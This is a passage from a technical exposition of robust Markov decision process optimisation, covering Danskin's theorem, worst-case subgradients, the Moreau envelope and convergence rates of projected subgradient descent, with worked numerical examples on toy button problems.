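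The theorem also shows that x = ½ is a stationary policy in the button problem. The two worst-case models have the table gradients (1.818, 1.488) and (1.488, 1.818), and their average is (1.653, 1.653). The probabilities of the two buttons must sum to one, so a subgradient with equal entries predicts no change along any valid move. The hull doesn't contain the zero table, and it rarely does in these problems, because nonnegative costs make the gradient entries nonnegative. A program that tests for stationarity by looking for a zero subgradient would therefore miss this policy. It has to check whether some subgradient predicts no improvement from moving to any other valid policy.

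### From Danskin to weakly convex functions

Danskin's theorem began as a statement about directional derivatives. *The directional derivative* (Danskin, 1967), a chapter of a book on max-min problems and weapons allocation, studied functions of a point in Euclidean space and a second variable in a compact space. In the robust problem, the policy is the point and the model is the second variable.

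*Generalized directional derivatives and subgradients of nonconvex functions* (Rockafellar, 1980) credits Clarke's 1973 thesis with extending subgradients to nonconvex functions, while still matching the ordinary gradient for smooth functions and the subgradients of convex analysis for convex ones. *Generalized gradients and applications* (Clarke, 1975) unified and extended results by Danskin and others in a theorem on functions defined as a maximum.

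Every Lipschitz function has Clarke subgradients, including −|x|, where at zero they fill the interval from −1 to 1. But Rockafellar (1981), in *Favorable Classes of Lipschitz Continuous Functions in Subgradient Optimization*, argued that minimisation algorithms seem to need properties that not every Lipschitz function has, and studied maxima of smooth functions as one favourable class. Φ belongs to this class, for which Clarke's and Fréchet's subgradients are the same. For weakly convex functions, Wang and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Vial, *Strong and weak convexity of sets and functions*.

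### Holding the worst-case model fixed

To apply Danskin's theorem, we differentiate J_P with respect to the policy while holding the worst-case model P fixed. The derivative has no extra term for the change in P, even though the adversary reacts to the policy.

The extra term is zero, as the earlier disc example shows. There the worst-case pair (q₁, q₂) slides along the edge of the disc as x changes, and at x = 0.6 it is (0.916, 0.777). If we hold the pair fixed, the probability that a press ends the episode, xq₁ + (1−x)q₂, changes with x at a rate of 0.916 − 0.777 = 0.139. We get the same rate by differentiating the maximised formula, ½ + ½√(x² + (1−x)²), which accounts for the adversary's reaction. The two rates agree because the adversary is at a maximum, so a small change in its choice has no first-order effect on the probability.

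However, the model that stays fixed must be a worst-case model for the current policy, and every term in the gradient formula must be computed under that model. Wang and Zou found an error of this kind in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, a 2020 paper by Russel, Benosman and Van Baar. They say the derivation ignored that the worst-case transitions depend on the policy, so the resulting formula used the ordinary action-value function instead of the robust one.

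The button problem shows how badly an update can fail when it uses the wrong action values. Suppose the best estimate of θ is ½, but the adversary may choose any θ from 0 to 1. Under the estimated model both buttons have the same expected cost, so their action values are equal for every policy, and an update based on those values never changes the policy. An agent at x = 1, where the worst-case return is the highest possible, would stay there. Updates based on the worst-case model would lower x.

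Finding the worst-case model once and then keeping it is just as harmful. At x = 0.6 that model is model 1, and descending on its return alone leads to x = 0, where model 2 raises the worst-case return to 1. The algorithm must therefore solve the adversary's problem again after every update, which is why that problem's difficulty matters so much in practice.

Wang and Zou's own formula for contamination sets is an example of a correct calculation. The adversary redirects a fraction R of all transitions. Between redirections, the process follows the estimated model with an effective discount factor of γ(1−R). The agent can reach a state either from its original starting point or after a redirection. The gradient has one term for each route, and both terms use the robust action values. Visits that come from the start have total weight 1/(1−γ+γR), and visits that follow a redirection have total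 weight γR/((1−γ)(1−γ+γR)). With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, these weights are 5.26 and 4.74, so nearly half of the gradient's weight is on visits that follow a redirection, even though the adversary redirects only one transition in ten.

### A worst-case gradient can point uphill

For a differentiable function, a short enough step against a nonzero gradient lowers the value. Danskin's theorem does not extend this guarantee to every worst-case gradient, though it is sometimes read that way. The best-known example comes from adversarial training, which trains a classifier, typically of images, on inputs that an adversary has altered slightly to maximise the classifier's error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) invokes Danskin's theorem to claim that the gradient at a worst-case input gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The paper acknowledges that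 its networks don't meet the theorem's exact assumptions, but reports that training on these gradients consistently reduced the loss anyway.

The claim is wrong even when the assumptions hold. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, show that a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial input can increase the worst-case loss. This can happen because the maximum in the formula for Φ′(π; v) runs over all worst-case models, so a direction lowers Φ only if it lowers the cost under every one of them. A step against the gradient of a worst-case model does lower Φ if that model is the only one, but it may not if several models tie.

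The buttons-and-desk problem has such a tie at x = 0.5 and v = 0.959, where v is the probability of the needlessly costly action at the desk. The line search got stuck there because a step against either worst-case gradient raises the worst-case return.

If the adversary minimised the objective instead of maximising it, the gradient at any of its best choices would give a descent direction. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) proves this for an attacker who alters an input and a model together to lower the same loss. Lowering any one function that attains the minimum of a collection is enough to lower that minimum, but lowering the maximum requires lowering every function that attains it.

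Let g* be the element of smallest norm in the hull ∂Φ(π). If there are no constraints and g* isn't zero, a short step against g* lowers Φ. For any other element g, the points between g* and g also lie in the hull, so none of them is shorter than g*, which implies g·g* ≥ ‖g*‖². The slope of every worst-case cost in the direction −g* is therefore at most −‖g*‖², and by the directional derivative formula Φ falls at this rate. No other direction gives a faster decrease per unit of distance. In the desk example, g* is the average of the two worst-case gradients, and a step against it lets the stuck line search make progress.

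For policy tables the smallest element can mislead, because rows must sum to one. Suppose that two tied models have gradients (1, 0) and (2, 3) in a state with two actions. The smallest element of their hull is (1, 0), and a step against it shifts probability to the second action. This helps under one model, but it raises the cost under the other. In fact no shift helps under both. Subtracting each gradient's average over the actions in a state removes the part that no valid move can use. It turns the gradients into (½, −½) and (−½, ½), whose hull contains zero, so the method correctly stays put. This correction is enough as long as every action has positive probability. In general, one can choose the policy π′ that minimises

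max over worst-case models P of ∇J_P(π)·(π′ − π) + ½‖π′ − π‖².

If the answer differs from π, then moving towards it lowers Φ. Without constraints it reduces to a step against g*.

Latorre and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction. There may be infinitely many worst-case inputs, so the algorithm works with a finite collection. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the algorithm to language tasks, explains that it computes the gradient at each adversarial example and searches for the best weighted average of these gradients. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable than with the standard method. But the standard method still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and they say that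 current theory can't explain this.

Such directions are difficult to use in robust reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, computing them requires finding every model tied for worst, and finding even one may be hard. Second, exact ties almost never occur during a run. When only one model is the worst, g* is its gradient, and a step of ordinary length can overshoot a nearby corner, as in the earlier run on the button problem. Including nearly tied models would help, though their gradients are generally not subgradients at the current policy. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a choice that doesn't attain the maximum yields a direction of zero, so descent stalls.

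In practice, most methods use the gradient of whichever worst-case model the adversary's solver finds. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this "the robust gradient", although there can be many. A step against this gradient may raise the worst-case return and still be useful, because it can bring the policy closer to a better one. In the desk example, a step of size 0.5 against the gradient of model 1 leads to x = 0.417 and v = 0.934. The worst-case return rises from 0.502 to 0.513, but the distance to the optimum at x = ½ and v = 0 falls from 0.959 to 0.938.

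Weak convexity says when to expect this. Let π* be an optimal policy and g any subgradient at π. Rearranging the inequality with the quadratic allowance gives

g·(π − π*) ≥ Φ(π) − Φ(π*) − (ℓ/2)‖π − π*‖².

If the right-hand side is positive, a short enough step against g reduces the distance to π*, whichever worst-case model is used to compute g. For a convex function, ℓ is zero, so the right-hand side is positive at every policy that isn't optimal. For Φ, it is positive only where the excess cost is larger than the allowance. Far from π*, the allowance can be larger, and then the inequality doesn't guarantee that the step leads towards the optimum.

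## Measuring progress with the Moreau envelope

To decide when to stop a descent method, we need a number that shrinks as the policy improves. The slope of Φ doesn't work, because in the two-button problem it grows from 0.244 at x = 0.6 to 0.320 at x = 0.51. The excess cost Φ(π) − min Φ would be ideal, but we don't know min Φ before solving the problem.

Another possible measure of progress is the length of the shortest subgradient at the current policy. This length is zero at x = ½ but about 0.33 at every other x nearby, so it would show no progress in a run that gets arbitrarily close to ½ without landing on it. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic Model-Based Minimization of Weakly Convex Functions*, call this measure highly discontinuous and point out that it need not tend to zero along the iterates. They instead check whether the current policy is close to a nearly stationary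 one.

### The envelope and the proximal point

For a parameter λ > 0, the Moreau envelope of the worst-case return is

Φ_λ(π) = min over π′ in Π of [ Φ(π′) + ‖π′ − π‖² / (2λ) ].

The minimised quantity is a policy's worst-case return plus a penalty for its distance from π. A smaller λ makes the penalty larger. The policy π̂ that attains the minimum is the proximal point of π.

Moreau (1965) introduced the construction in *Proximité et dualité dans un espace hilbertien* for use in the mechanics of systems with one-sided constraints. He treated only convex functions and presented the proximal point as a generalisation of projection. If a function is zero on a closed convex set and infinite elsewhere, the proximal point of z is the point of the set nearest to z. For the worst-case return, the proximal point π′ must also be a valid policy. Kitamura and colleagues ensure this by setting the objective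 to infinity outside Π, which gives the same formula.

In the two-button problem, with λ = 0.4 and distance measured in x, the proximal point of x = 0.6 is the y that minimises Φ(y) + (y − 0.6)²/0.8. (On the policy table, squared distances are twice as large, so the same envelope has λ = 0.8.) As y decreases from 0.6 to ½, Φ falls at a rate between 0.244 and 0.331, while the distance term rises at a rate of (0.6 − y)/0.4, which reaches only 0.25 at y = ½. Both terms rise as y decreases below ½. The proximal point is therefore exactly ½, and the envelope at 0.6 is 0.909 + 0.01/0.8 = 0.922, compared with a worst-case return of 0.938.

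The same reasoning applies to every x within 0.4 × 0.331 = 0.132 of ½. All these policies have ½ as their proximal point, so over this range the envelope is the parabola 0.909 + (x − ½)²/0.8, which has no corner.

### Why λ has to be below 1/ℓ

If the inner problem had several solutions, "the" proximal point would make no sense. Weak convexity rules this out when λ is small enough. Expanding the square gives

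Φ(π′) + ‖π′ − π‖²/(2λ) = [ Φ(π′) + (ℓ/2)‖π′‖² ] + ½(1/λ − ℓ)‖π′‖² − π·π′/λ + ‖π‖²/(2λ).

The bracket is convex because Φ is ℓ-weakly convex. The last two terms are linear and constant in π′, respectively. If λ < 1/ℓ, the remaining term is a quadratic with a positive coefficient, so the whole expression is strongly convex with constant m = 1/λ − ℓ. This means that it stays convex after we subtract (m/2)‖π′‖². A strongly convex function exceeds its minimum by at least m/2 times the squared distance from the minimiser, so it has at most one minimiser.

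In the button problem ℓ is 1.082 in x, so λ has to be below 0.924. With λ = 1.5, which is too large, the inner problem has two solutions at x ≈ 0.973, y = ½ and y ≈ 0.667. As x passes this value, the best y jumps from one to the other and the slope of the envelope drops from 0.315 to 0.204, so the envelope has a corner at a policy where Φ has none.

### The gradient formula

For λ < 1/ℓ the envelope has a gradient everywhere, and it needs only the proximal point:

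∇Φ_λ(π) = (π − π̂)/λ.

Renaud, Leclaire and Papadakis (2025), in *On the Moreau Envelope Properties of Weakly Convex Functions*, give an elementary proof. Shift π by a small table u. The old proximal point is still available, though perhaps no longer the best choice, so

Φ_λ(π + u) ≤ Φ(π̂) + ‖π + u − π̂‖²/(2λ) = Φ_λ(π) + (π − π̂)·u/λ + ‖u‖²/(2λ).

This bounds the envelope from above by a linear function plus an error of order ‖u‖². For the lower bound, they show that the envelope is itself weakly convex, with constant ℓ/(1 − λℓ), so the average of its values at π + u and π − u can fall below Φ_λ(π) by at most order ‖u‖². Since the upper bound limits the value at π − u, the value at π + u can fall below the linear function by at most order ‖u‖². The envelope therefore matches the linear function up to an error of order ‖u‖², so the slope of that function is the envelope's gradient at π.

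The formula can be rearranged as π̂ = π − λ∇Φ_λ(π), so moving from π to the proximal point π̂ is one step of gradient descent on the envelope with step size λ.

Renaud and colleagues prove that the envelope's gradient changes by at most max(1/λ, ℓ/(1 − λℓ)) times the distance moved, and they know of no sharper constant in the literature. In the example this constant is 2.5, so moving x by 0.01 changes the envelope's gradient by at most 0.025, while the slope of Φ can jump by 0.661 over the same distance.

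At x = 0.6 the envelope's gradient is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. At x = 0.51 it is 0.025, and at ½ it is zero. We can also apply it to the earlier run that never settled:

| Step | x | Φ(x) | Size of slope | Proximal point | Size of envelope gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.938 | 0.244 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.916 | 0.308 | 0.500 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.945 | 0.224 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
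| 3 | 0.520 | 0.916 | 0.310 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.946 | 0.222 | 0.495 | 0.326 |
| 5 | 0.476 | 0.917 | 0.306 | 0.500 | 0.060 |

Ranking the six policies by slope exactly reverses their true order, because the slope is steeper at better policies. Ranking them by the envelope's gradient correctly puts steps 1, 3 and 5 ahead of the others, with step 3 first, and swaps only steps 2 and 4.

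Under a single model, the length of the Moreau envelope's gradient adds little to the usual measure, which is the length of a projected gradient step divided by its step size. Davis and Drusvyatskiy quote a result that, for a smooth objective on a convex set, the usual measure is between ¼ times and about 2.6 times the length of the envelope's gradient when the step size is 1/ℓ and λ = 1/(2ℓ).

### The minimum stays where it was

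Unlike most ways of smoothing a function, the Moreau envelope Φ_λ leaves the minimum of Φ in place. Minimising Φ_λ over π means minimising Φ(π′) + ‖π′ − π‖²/(2λ) over both π and π′. For any π′, the best π is π′ itself, which makes the quadratic term zero and leaves only Φ(π′) to minimise, so Φ_λ and Φ have the same minimum value.

The minimisers agree too. Let m* be the common minimum. If π minimises Φ, then Φ_λ(π) ≤ Φ(π) = m*, because π′ = π is always an option in the inner problem, so π minimises the envelope as well. Conversely, if π minimises the envelope, then

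m* = Φ(π̂) + ‖π̂ − π‖²/(2λ) ≥ m* + ‖π̂ − π‖²/(2λ),

which forces π̂ = π and Φ(π) = m*. (The printed proof in Renaud and colleagues has a slip in the first direction. It bounds the envelope from below by the function at the same point, although the envelope is never above the function. Bounding it by the minimum instead repairs the argument.)

The envelope's gradient is also zero at a policy π if and only if π is stationary for Φ. The gradient is zero exactly when π equals its proximal point π̂. This happens if and only if no feasible direction from π lowers the inner objective to first order. Because the distance penalty has zero slope at π′ = π, that condition is the same as π being stationary for Φ. Renaud and colleagues give two equivalent tests, Φ_λ(π) = Φ(π) and Φ(π̂) = Φ(π).

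The envelope is still not convex. In the button problem, it curves upward within 0.132 of ½ and downward farther away. Its weak-convexity constant there is ℓ/(1 − λℓ) = 1.908, which is larger than Φ's constant of 1.082.

### What a small gradient certifies

Suppose that the envelope's gradient at π has length ε. Davis and Drusvyatskiy read off three facts about the proximal point.

1. It is close to π: ‖π̂ − π‖ = λε. This is the gradient formula again.

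2. It is no worse than π: Φ(π̂) ≤ Φ(π). In fact it is better by at least λε²/2, because the inner minimum includes a distance charge of that size and still can't exceed Φ(π). So a large envelope gradient means that a better policy lies within reach.

3. It is nearly stationary. Since π̂ solves the inner problem, no move from π̂ towards another policy π′ lowers the inner objective to first order. Along the direction v = π′ − π̂ the distance charge changes at the rate (π̂ − π)·v/λ, which is at most ε‖v‖. The worst-case return can therefore fall at a rate of at most ε per unit of distance, or the total would fall.

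The third fact concerns each direction separately. Kitamura and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a single subgradient g at π̂ satisfies g·(π̂ − π′) ≤ ∇Φ_λ(π)·(π̂ − π′) for every policy π′. The right-hand side is at most ε‖π̂ − π′‖, and any two policies are at most √(2|S|) apart, where |S| is the number of states. Estimated linearly with g, the improvement from switching from π̂ to any other policy is therefore at most ε√(2|S|).

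We can then carry a statement about Φ(π̂) back to π. The worst-case return is Lipschitz with constant L, so Φ(π) exceeds Φ(π̂) by at most Lλε. Kitamura and colleagues use λ = 1/(2ρ), where ρ = 2|A|/(1−γ)³ is a simpler bound just above ℓ. The excess is then at most (1−γ)ε/(4√|A|), which is less than 0.018ε for two actions and γ = 0.9.

The certificate applies to the proximal point of π, not to π itself. At x = 0.51 the envelope's gradient is only 0.025, yet decreasing x lowers the worst-case return at a rate of 0.320. The nearly stationary policy is the proximal point, at x = ½, so a user who wants such a policy has to compute that point and use it instead of π. Often this doesn't matter, since the two policies have nearly the same worst-case return.

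It also doesn't show that either policy is good, partly because a moderate gradient is ambiguous. At x = 1, where the worst-case return is the highest possible, the proximal point is 0.957 and the envelope's gradient is 0.108, less than half its value at 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.15, the test would accept the worst policy in the problem. It singles out policies near ½ only if the tolerance is below 0.108.

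Even a zero gradient of the envelope guarantees only stationarity. Kitamura and colleagues construct a problem with two models in which a stationary policy has a worst-case return of 0.505, although another policy achieves a better value of 0.1. The envelope is flat at the worse policy. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) states that for s-rectangular sets, every stationary point of the envelope is globally optimal. However, this claim is taken from Wang and colleagues. Kitamura and colleagues found an error in the proof, and the question is open for s-rectangular sets.

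### The price of a loose constant

We could use λ = 0.4 because we know the true ℓ of the button problem. Someone who knows only the general bounds has to use a much smaller λ. With ρ = 4,000, Kitamura and colleagues' choice is λ = 1/8,000 on the policy table, or 1/16,000 in x. Only policies within 0.00002 of ½ then have ½ as their proximal point. At x = 0.51 the proximal point is 0.50998 and the envelope's gradient is 0.320, which equals the slope to three decimals.

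So with the guaranteed λ, the envelope's gradient is almost as unhelpful as the slope until the policy is very close to the corner. The theorems still hold, but a run that has reached a good policy by any practical standard may still have a large envelope gradient. When comparing papers, a result such as "envelope gradient below 0.1" means little without the λ used.

A user can still show that a policy is nearly stationary when λ is above 1/ℓ, even though the inner problem can then have several local minima and the envelope may lose its gradient. The derivation of the third fact used only that no direction from π̂ lowers the inner objective to first order. Any policy with that property is nearly stationary, to within its distance from π divided by λ, whatever the size of λ and however the user found the policy. If its inner objective is also at most Φ(π), the policy is no worse than π. But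 above 1/ℓ, the user is no longer assured that a solver will find such a policy close to π when one exists.

### Estimating it

Measuring the gradient at π requires solving the inner problem, at least approximately. A subgradient method can do this, starting from π′ = π. Each step moves against the sum of a subgradient of Φ at π′ and (π′ − π)/λ, the gradient of the distance penalty, then projects back onto Π. When λ is below 1/ℓ, the inner problem is strongly convex, which makes it easier than minimising Φ. For problems of this kind, Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that a number of steps proportional to 1/(mδ) is enough to get within δ of the minimum.

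When the set of models is finite, the inner objective is the maximum of smooth, strongly convex functions, one per model, so standard convex optimisation software can also minimise it.

Moreau remarked that estimating the envelope's value is much simpler than locating the proximal point. Any trial policy gives an upper bound on the value. From x = 0.6 in the example, the trial y = 0.52 gives a bound of 0.9235, and the true value is 0.9216. But the gradient depends on the proximal point itself, and the same trial gives a gradient of 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 instead of 0.25. The error in the gradient is the error in the proximal point divided by λ, so with λ = 1/8,000, an error of 0.00001 in the policy shifts the gradient estimate by 0.08.

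Because the inner objective is m-strongly convex, a point whose objective value is within δ of the minimum is at most √(2δ/m) from the proximal point. Together with the step count, this bound implies that estimating the envelope's gradient to within ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of steps. Every step also needs a new worst-case model. Finding one can be NP-hard for non-rectangular uncertainty sets, as Li and colleagues recall, and the estimate may then be infeasible to compute.

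Davis and Drusvyatskiy showed that the plain projected subgradient method drives the envelope's gradient down without computing the envelope or any proximal point of the objective. The envelope appears only in the proof, as the quantity that the steps reduce on average. An earlier scheme ran gradient descent on the envelope itself, with an inner loop to approximate each proximal point. A user can run the subgradient method without choosing λ, and solve the inner problem only to check the few policies that look worth keeping.

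## Running projected subgradient descent: step sizes and guarantees

The run that never settled on the two-button problem took the same kind of step as projected subgradient descent. It failed because its step size was too large for the accuracy we wanted. With a small enough step size, the method provably brings the gradient of the Moreau envelope as close to zero as we like, for every compact uncertainty set and every starting policy.

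### The algorithm

Choose a starting policy π₁, a number of updates T and a step size η. Then, for t = 1, …, T:

1. Find a worst-case model P_t for π_t. Record the cost of π_t under it, which is Φ(π_t).
2. Solve the Bellman equations under P_t for the action values Q, and a second linear system for the visit frequencies d. Set g_t(s,a) = d(s)Q(s,a)/(1−γ).
3. Subtract ηg_t from the policy table.
4. In each state, replace the resulting row with the nearest probability distribution.
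5. Store the new table as π_{t+1}.

Wang and colleagues call their version a double-loop method because step 1 usually needs an iterative solver of its own. For now we assume this solver is exact.

Step 4 finds the nearest distribution by subtracting one number τ from every entry of the row and setting negative results to zero. Sorting the entries is enough to find the τ that makes the new row sum to one. For example, suppose a state has action probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient entries are (12, 4, 1) and η = 0.1. The raw step gives (−0.7, −0.1, 0.1). Subtracting τ = −0.5 gives (−0.2, 0.4, 0.6), and setting the negative entry to zero gives the new row (0, 0.4, 0.6).

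### Why the envelope goes down

In a 2018 paper, Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove a convergence rate for the subgradient method in less than a page. With λ = 1/(2ℓ), the distance penalty in the envelope is ℓ‖π′ − π‖². Let π̂_t be the proximal point of π_t, and let G_t be the norm of the envelope's gradient at π_t. The gradient formula then gives ‖π_t − π̂_t‖ = G_t/(2ℓ).

First, compare the next iterate with the current proximal point. The envelope at π_{t+1} is a minimum over all policies, and π̂_t is one of them, so

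Φ_λ(π_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(π̂_t) + ℓ‖π_{t+1} − π̂_t‖².

Second, remove the projection. Projecting onto a convex set never takes a point farther from a member of that set, and π̂_t is a valid policy. We can therefore replace π_{t+1} on the right with the raw step π_t − ηg_t. Expanding the square and using ‖g_t‖ ≤ L gives

Φ_λ(π_{t+1}) ≤ Φ_λ(π_t) − 2ℓη g_t·(π_t − π̂_t) + ℓη²L².

Third, bound the inner product from below. By weak convexity,

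g_t·(π_t − π̂_t) ≥ Φ(π_t) − Φ(π̂_t) − (ℓ/2)‖π_t − π̂_t‖².

The inner objective is strongly convex with constant ℓ, so its value at π_t exceeds its minimum by at least (ℓ/2)‖π_t − π̂_t‖². This means that Φ(π_t) − Φ(π̂_t) is at least (3ℓ/2)‖π_t − π̂_t‖², and the inner product is at least ℓ‖π_t − π̂_t‖² = G_t²/(4ℓ). Substituting this gives

Φ_λ(π_{t+1}) ≤ Φ_λ(π_t) − (η/2)G_t² + ℓη²L².

The third step is why the method can use any worst-case gradient, even if stepping against it increases the worst-case cost. The proximal point π̂_t is close enough to π_t that the quadratic allowance is always smaller than the difference in cost. A short step therefore moves the policy closer to π̂_t, whichever of the tied models the solver returns.

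### Choosing the step size

Let Δ be the initial gap Φ_λ(π₁) − min Φ. Adding up the inequality over T updates and rearranging gives

average of G_t² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2ℓηL².

The first term is large if the steps are too short to cover the distance in T updates. The second comes from overshooting and does not shrink as T grows. The earlier run on the buttons used a step of 0.5 in x, the true ℓ is 1.082 and the slope is at most 0.331. These values make the second term 0.118, which allows a typical G_t of 0.34. No policy in that problem has an envelope gradient that large, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the run.

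Subgradients do not shrink near a corner, so only a smaller step size reduces the overshoot. With η = 1/√T, both terms are of order 1/√T, so the smallest G_t is of order T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many updates.

The rule η = 1/√T ignores the size of the constants. If ℓ, L and Δ are known, the best constant step is

η = √(Δ/(ℓL²T)), which gives an average G_t² of at most 4√(ℓL²Δ/T).

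Taking T = 16ℓL²Δ/ε⁴ and η = ε²/(4ℓL²) is enough to reach a gradient of length ε. The step size no longer depends on Δ, so a user who doesn't know the gap can set η from the target accuracy and run for longer. The optimal cost under any single model in the set is a lower bound on min Φ, so subtracting it from Φ(π₁) gives an upper bound on Δ.

A user who doesn't want to fix T in advance can take η_t = c/√t for some constant c, but the bound then has an extra factor of order log T. Wang and colleagues use a constant step δ/√T, where the user chooses δ.

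Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that mirror descent with linearly growing step sizes converges to an optimal policy. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance in the projected step with a more general measure of distance. The claim fails in the buttons example when that measure is the squared distance itself. The slope of Φ is at least 0.1 everywhere, and a step of size η moves x by η/2 times the slope. Once η exceeds 20, every update sends x from one end of its range to the other, and both ends have the highest possible worst-case return.

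### Which policy to keep

The theorem bounds an average over the run, so at least one iterate does as well as the average or better, but it may not be the last one. In the buttons example, the last update can move x across the corner and leave it farther from ½ than before.

Finding the iterate with the smallest G_t requires solving a proximal problem for each one. Davis and Drusvyatskiy avoid this by returning a random iterate, chosen with probability proportional to its step size. Its expected squared gradient is at most the bound above, so with probability at least one half its squared gradient is at most twice the bound. Drawing several iterates and checking each makes a bad result unlikely.

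A natural choice in practice is to keep the iterate with the lowest recorded Φ(π_t), which takes no extra computation. Its worst-case return is no higher than that of the iterate the theorem covers, and users usually care most about that return. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy has a small envelope gradient.

### The constants

Kitamura and colleagues put the general constants for robust Markov decision processes into the theorem. With η = 1/√T, the smallest gradient length over the run is at most

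T^(−1/4) · √( 4/(1−γ) + 4|A|²/(1−γ)⁷ ).

For two actions and γ = 0.9, the factor is about 12,650. Guaranteeing a length of 1 therefore requires 12,650⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ updates, or ten months at a billion updates per second.

Much of this count comes from the step-size rule. Under the square root, the term for the initial gap is 40 and the overshoot term is 160 million. The run has to be this long only to make the step 1/√T small enough. With the tuned step, using Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) = 10 and the same bounds for ℓ and L, the count falls to 1.3 × 10¹⁰, two million times fewer iterations. Halving 1−γ multiplies the first count by about 16,000 but the second by only 256.

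We can also reduce the number of updates without changing the algorithm. Adding the same number to every gradient entry in a state does not affect the projected step, so the proof still works if we subtract each state's average from its entries in g_t. For the buttons at x = ½, this reduces the gradient's length from 2.35 to 0.23 and its square by a factor of 100. In general, it halves the bound on L and divides the number of updates by four.

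Even so, the guarantee is of little use numerically. In the button problem, the envelope's gradient on the policy table never exceeds 0.234, so every policy meets a tolerance of 1. Ruling out the worst policy, x = 1, requires a tolerance below 0.07, which multiplies both counts by about 40,000.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or models, and it holds for any starting point. It rules out the failure seen on the buttons-and-desk problem, where the line search stopped permanently at a policy that was not stationary. It also shows how the number of iterations needed scales with the accuracy, the discount factor and the number of actions.

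Real runs can be much faster than the guarantee, because the general constants are much too large for most problems and the proof adds the full overshoot ℓη²L² for every update, although a run overshoots mostly near corners. Using the true constants for the buttons problem removes the first effect and isolates the second. Measured in x from a start at 0.6, the initial gap is 0.0108. For a target of 0.05, the formulas give a step of 0.0053 and about 3,300 updates. The actual run reaches the target in 54 updates, because it moves steadily towards the corner and overshoots only once it arrives. A larger step does even better at first. With a step of 0.05 in x, seven updates bring x to 0.504, where the worst-case return is 0.001 above its minimum.

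Lin and colleagues' experiments show a similar gap on randomly generated problems with 5 or 10 states, 5 or 6 actions and γ = 0.95. They chose step sizes from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and ran 500 or 1,000 updates in total, counting updates to both the model and the policy. The worst-case return fell quickly at first and then slowly, and the double-loop method sometimes oscillated. With six actions and costs rescaled to at most 1, the formula of Kitamura and colleagues requires 3.4 × 10²² updates for a gradient length of 1, with steps billions of times smaller than those in the experiments. But the plots show the worst-case return, not the envelope's gradient, so they don't establish how close the final policies were to stationary.

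### Faster rates, and what they assume

Comparisons between convergence rates are easy to get wrong because ε does not always measure the same thing.

| Problem and method | Order of updates | Quantity brought below ε |
|---|---|---|
| One model, exact gradients | 1/ε | Excess cost |
| Smooth nonconvex function, exact gradients | 1/ε² | Gradient length |
| Smooth nonconvex function, sampled gradients | 1/ε⁴ | Gradient length |
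| Convex nonsmooth function | 1/ε², up to logarithms | Envelope gradient length |
| Weakly convex function, exact or sampled subgradients | 1/ε⁴ | Envelope gradient length |

The convex rate comes from a follow-up note by Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), *Complexity of finding near-stationary points of convex functions stochastically*. Achieving this rate requires a modified method that runs in several rounds.

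For ordinary Markov decision processes, projected gradient descent reaches an excess cost of ε in on the order of 1/ε updates. The cost is smooth, so each update lowers it by an amount proportional to the squared gradient norm, and the excess cost e is at most a constant times the gradient norm. Each update therefore reduces e by at least a constant times e², so e falls like 1/t after t updates. For the robust problem, Kitamura and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/ε⁴ when the excess cost is at most a constant D′ times the norm of the Moreau envelope's gradient. They leave open whether this rate is tight.

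It isn't, because the argument for smooth costs also works on the envelope if the step is small enough. Let η = ε²/(4D′²ℓL²), and suppose the excess cost stays above ε. Then the gradient is always above ε/D′, so the overshoot cancels at most half of the decrease, and each update lowers the envelope by at least ηG_t²/4. The envelope comes within ε of its minimum after at most 4D′²/(ηε) updates, and the same number of further updates would take it below its minimum, which is impossible. So some iterate has an excess cost of at most ε within 32D′⁴ℓL²/ε³ updates. This bound is of order 1/ε³, which is still much worse than 1/ε, and it requires steps of order T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

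A 2023 paper by Kumar and colleagues reports the full 1/ε rate for s-rectangular sets. Lin and colleagues point out that this result assumes the robust objective is smooth, which is false for many uncertainty sets. The assumption holds for the disc of ending probabilities described earlier, where the worst-case model changes gradually with the policy. It fails when the adversary picks a single θ between 0 and 1, although that set is also convex and s-rectangular. A user has to check that the worst-case model does not jump before relying on such a rate.

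### Can a better method avoid the fourth power?

No method that uses only the function's values and subgradients can do so for weakly convex functions in general. Li and Pan (2026), in *Optimal Oracle Complexity for Weakly Convex Optimization*, prove that every such method needs at least a constant times ℓL²Δ/ε⁴ queries when ε is small. This matches the tuned bound above up to a numerical constant. The result covers randomised methods and holds even if each query returns the complete set of subgradients. In a robust problem, such a query would return the gradients for all the tied worst-case models at once.

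The proof constructs a function from a chain of blocks, each a maximum of linear pieces. Each query reveals only a few new coordinates, and a block becomes active only after the method has made enough progress in the previous one. To find a nearly stationary point, a method must uncover on the order of L²/ε² coordinates in each of about ℓΔ/ε² blocks, and multiplying these two quantities gives the bound.

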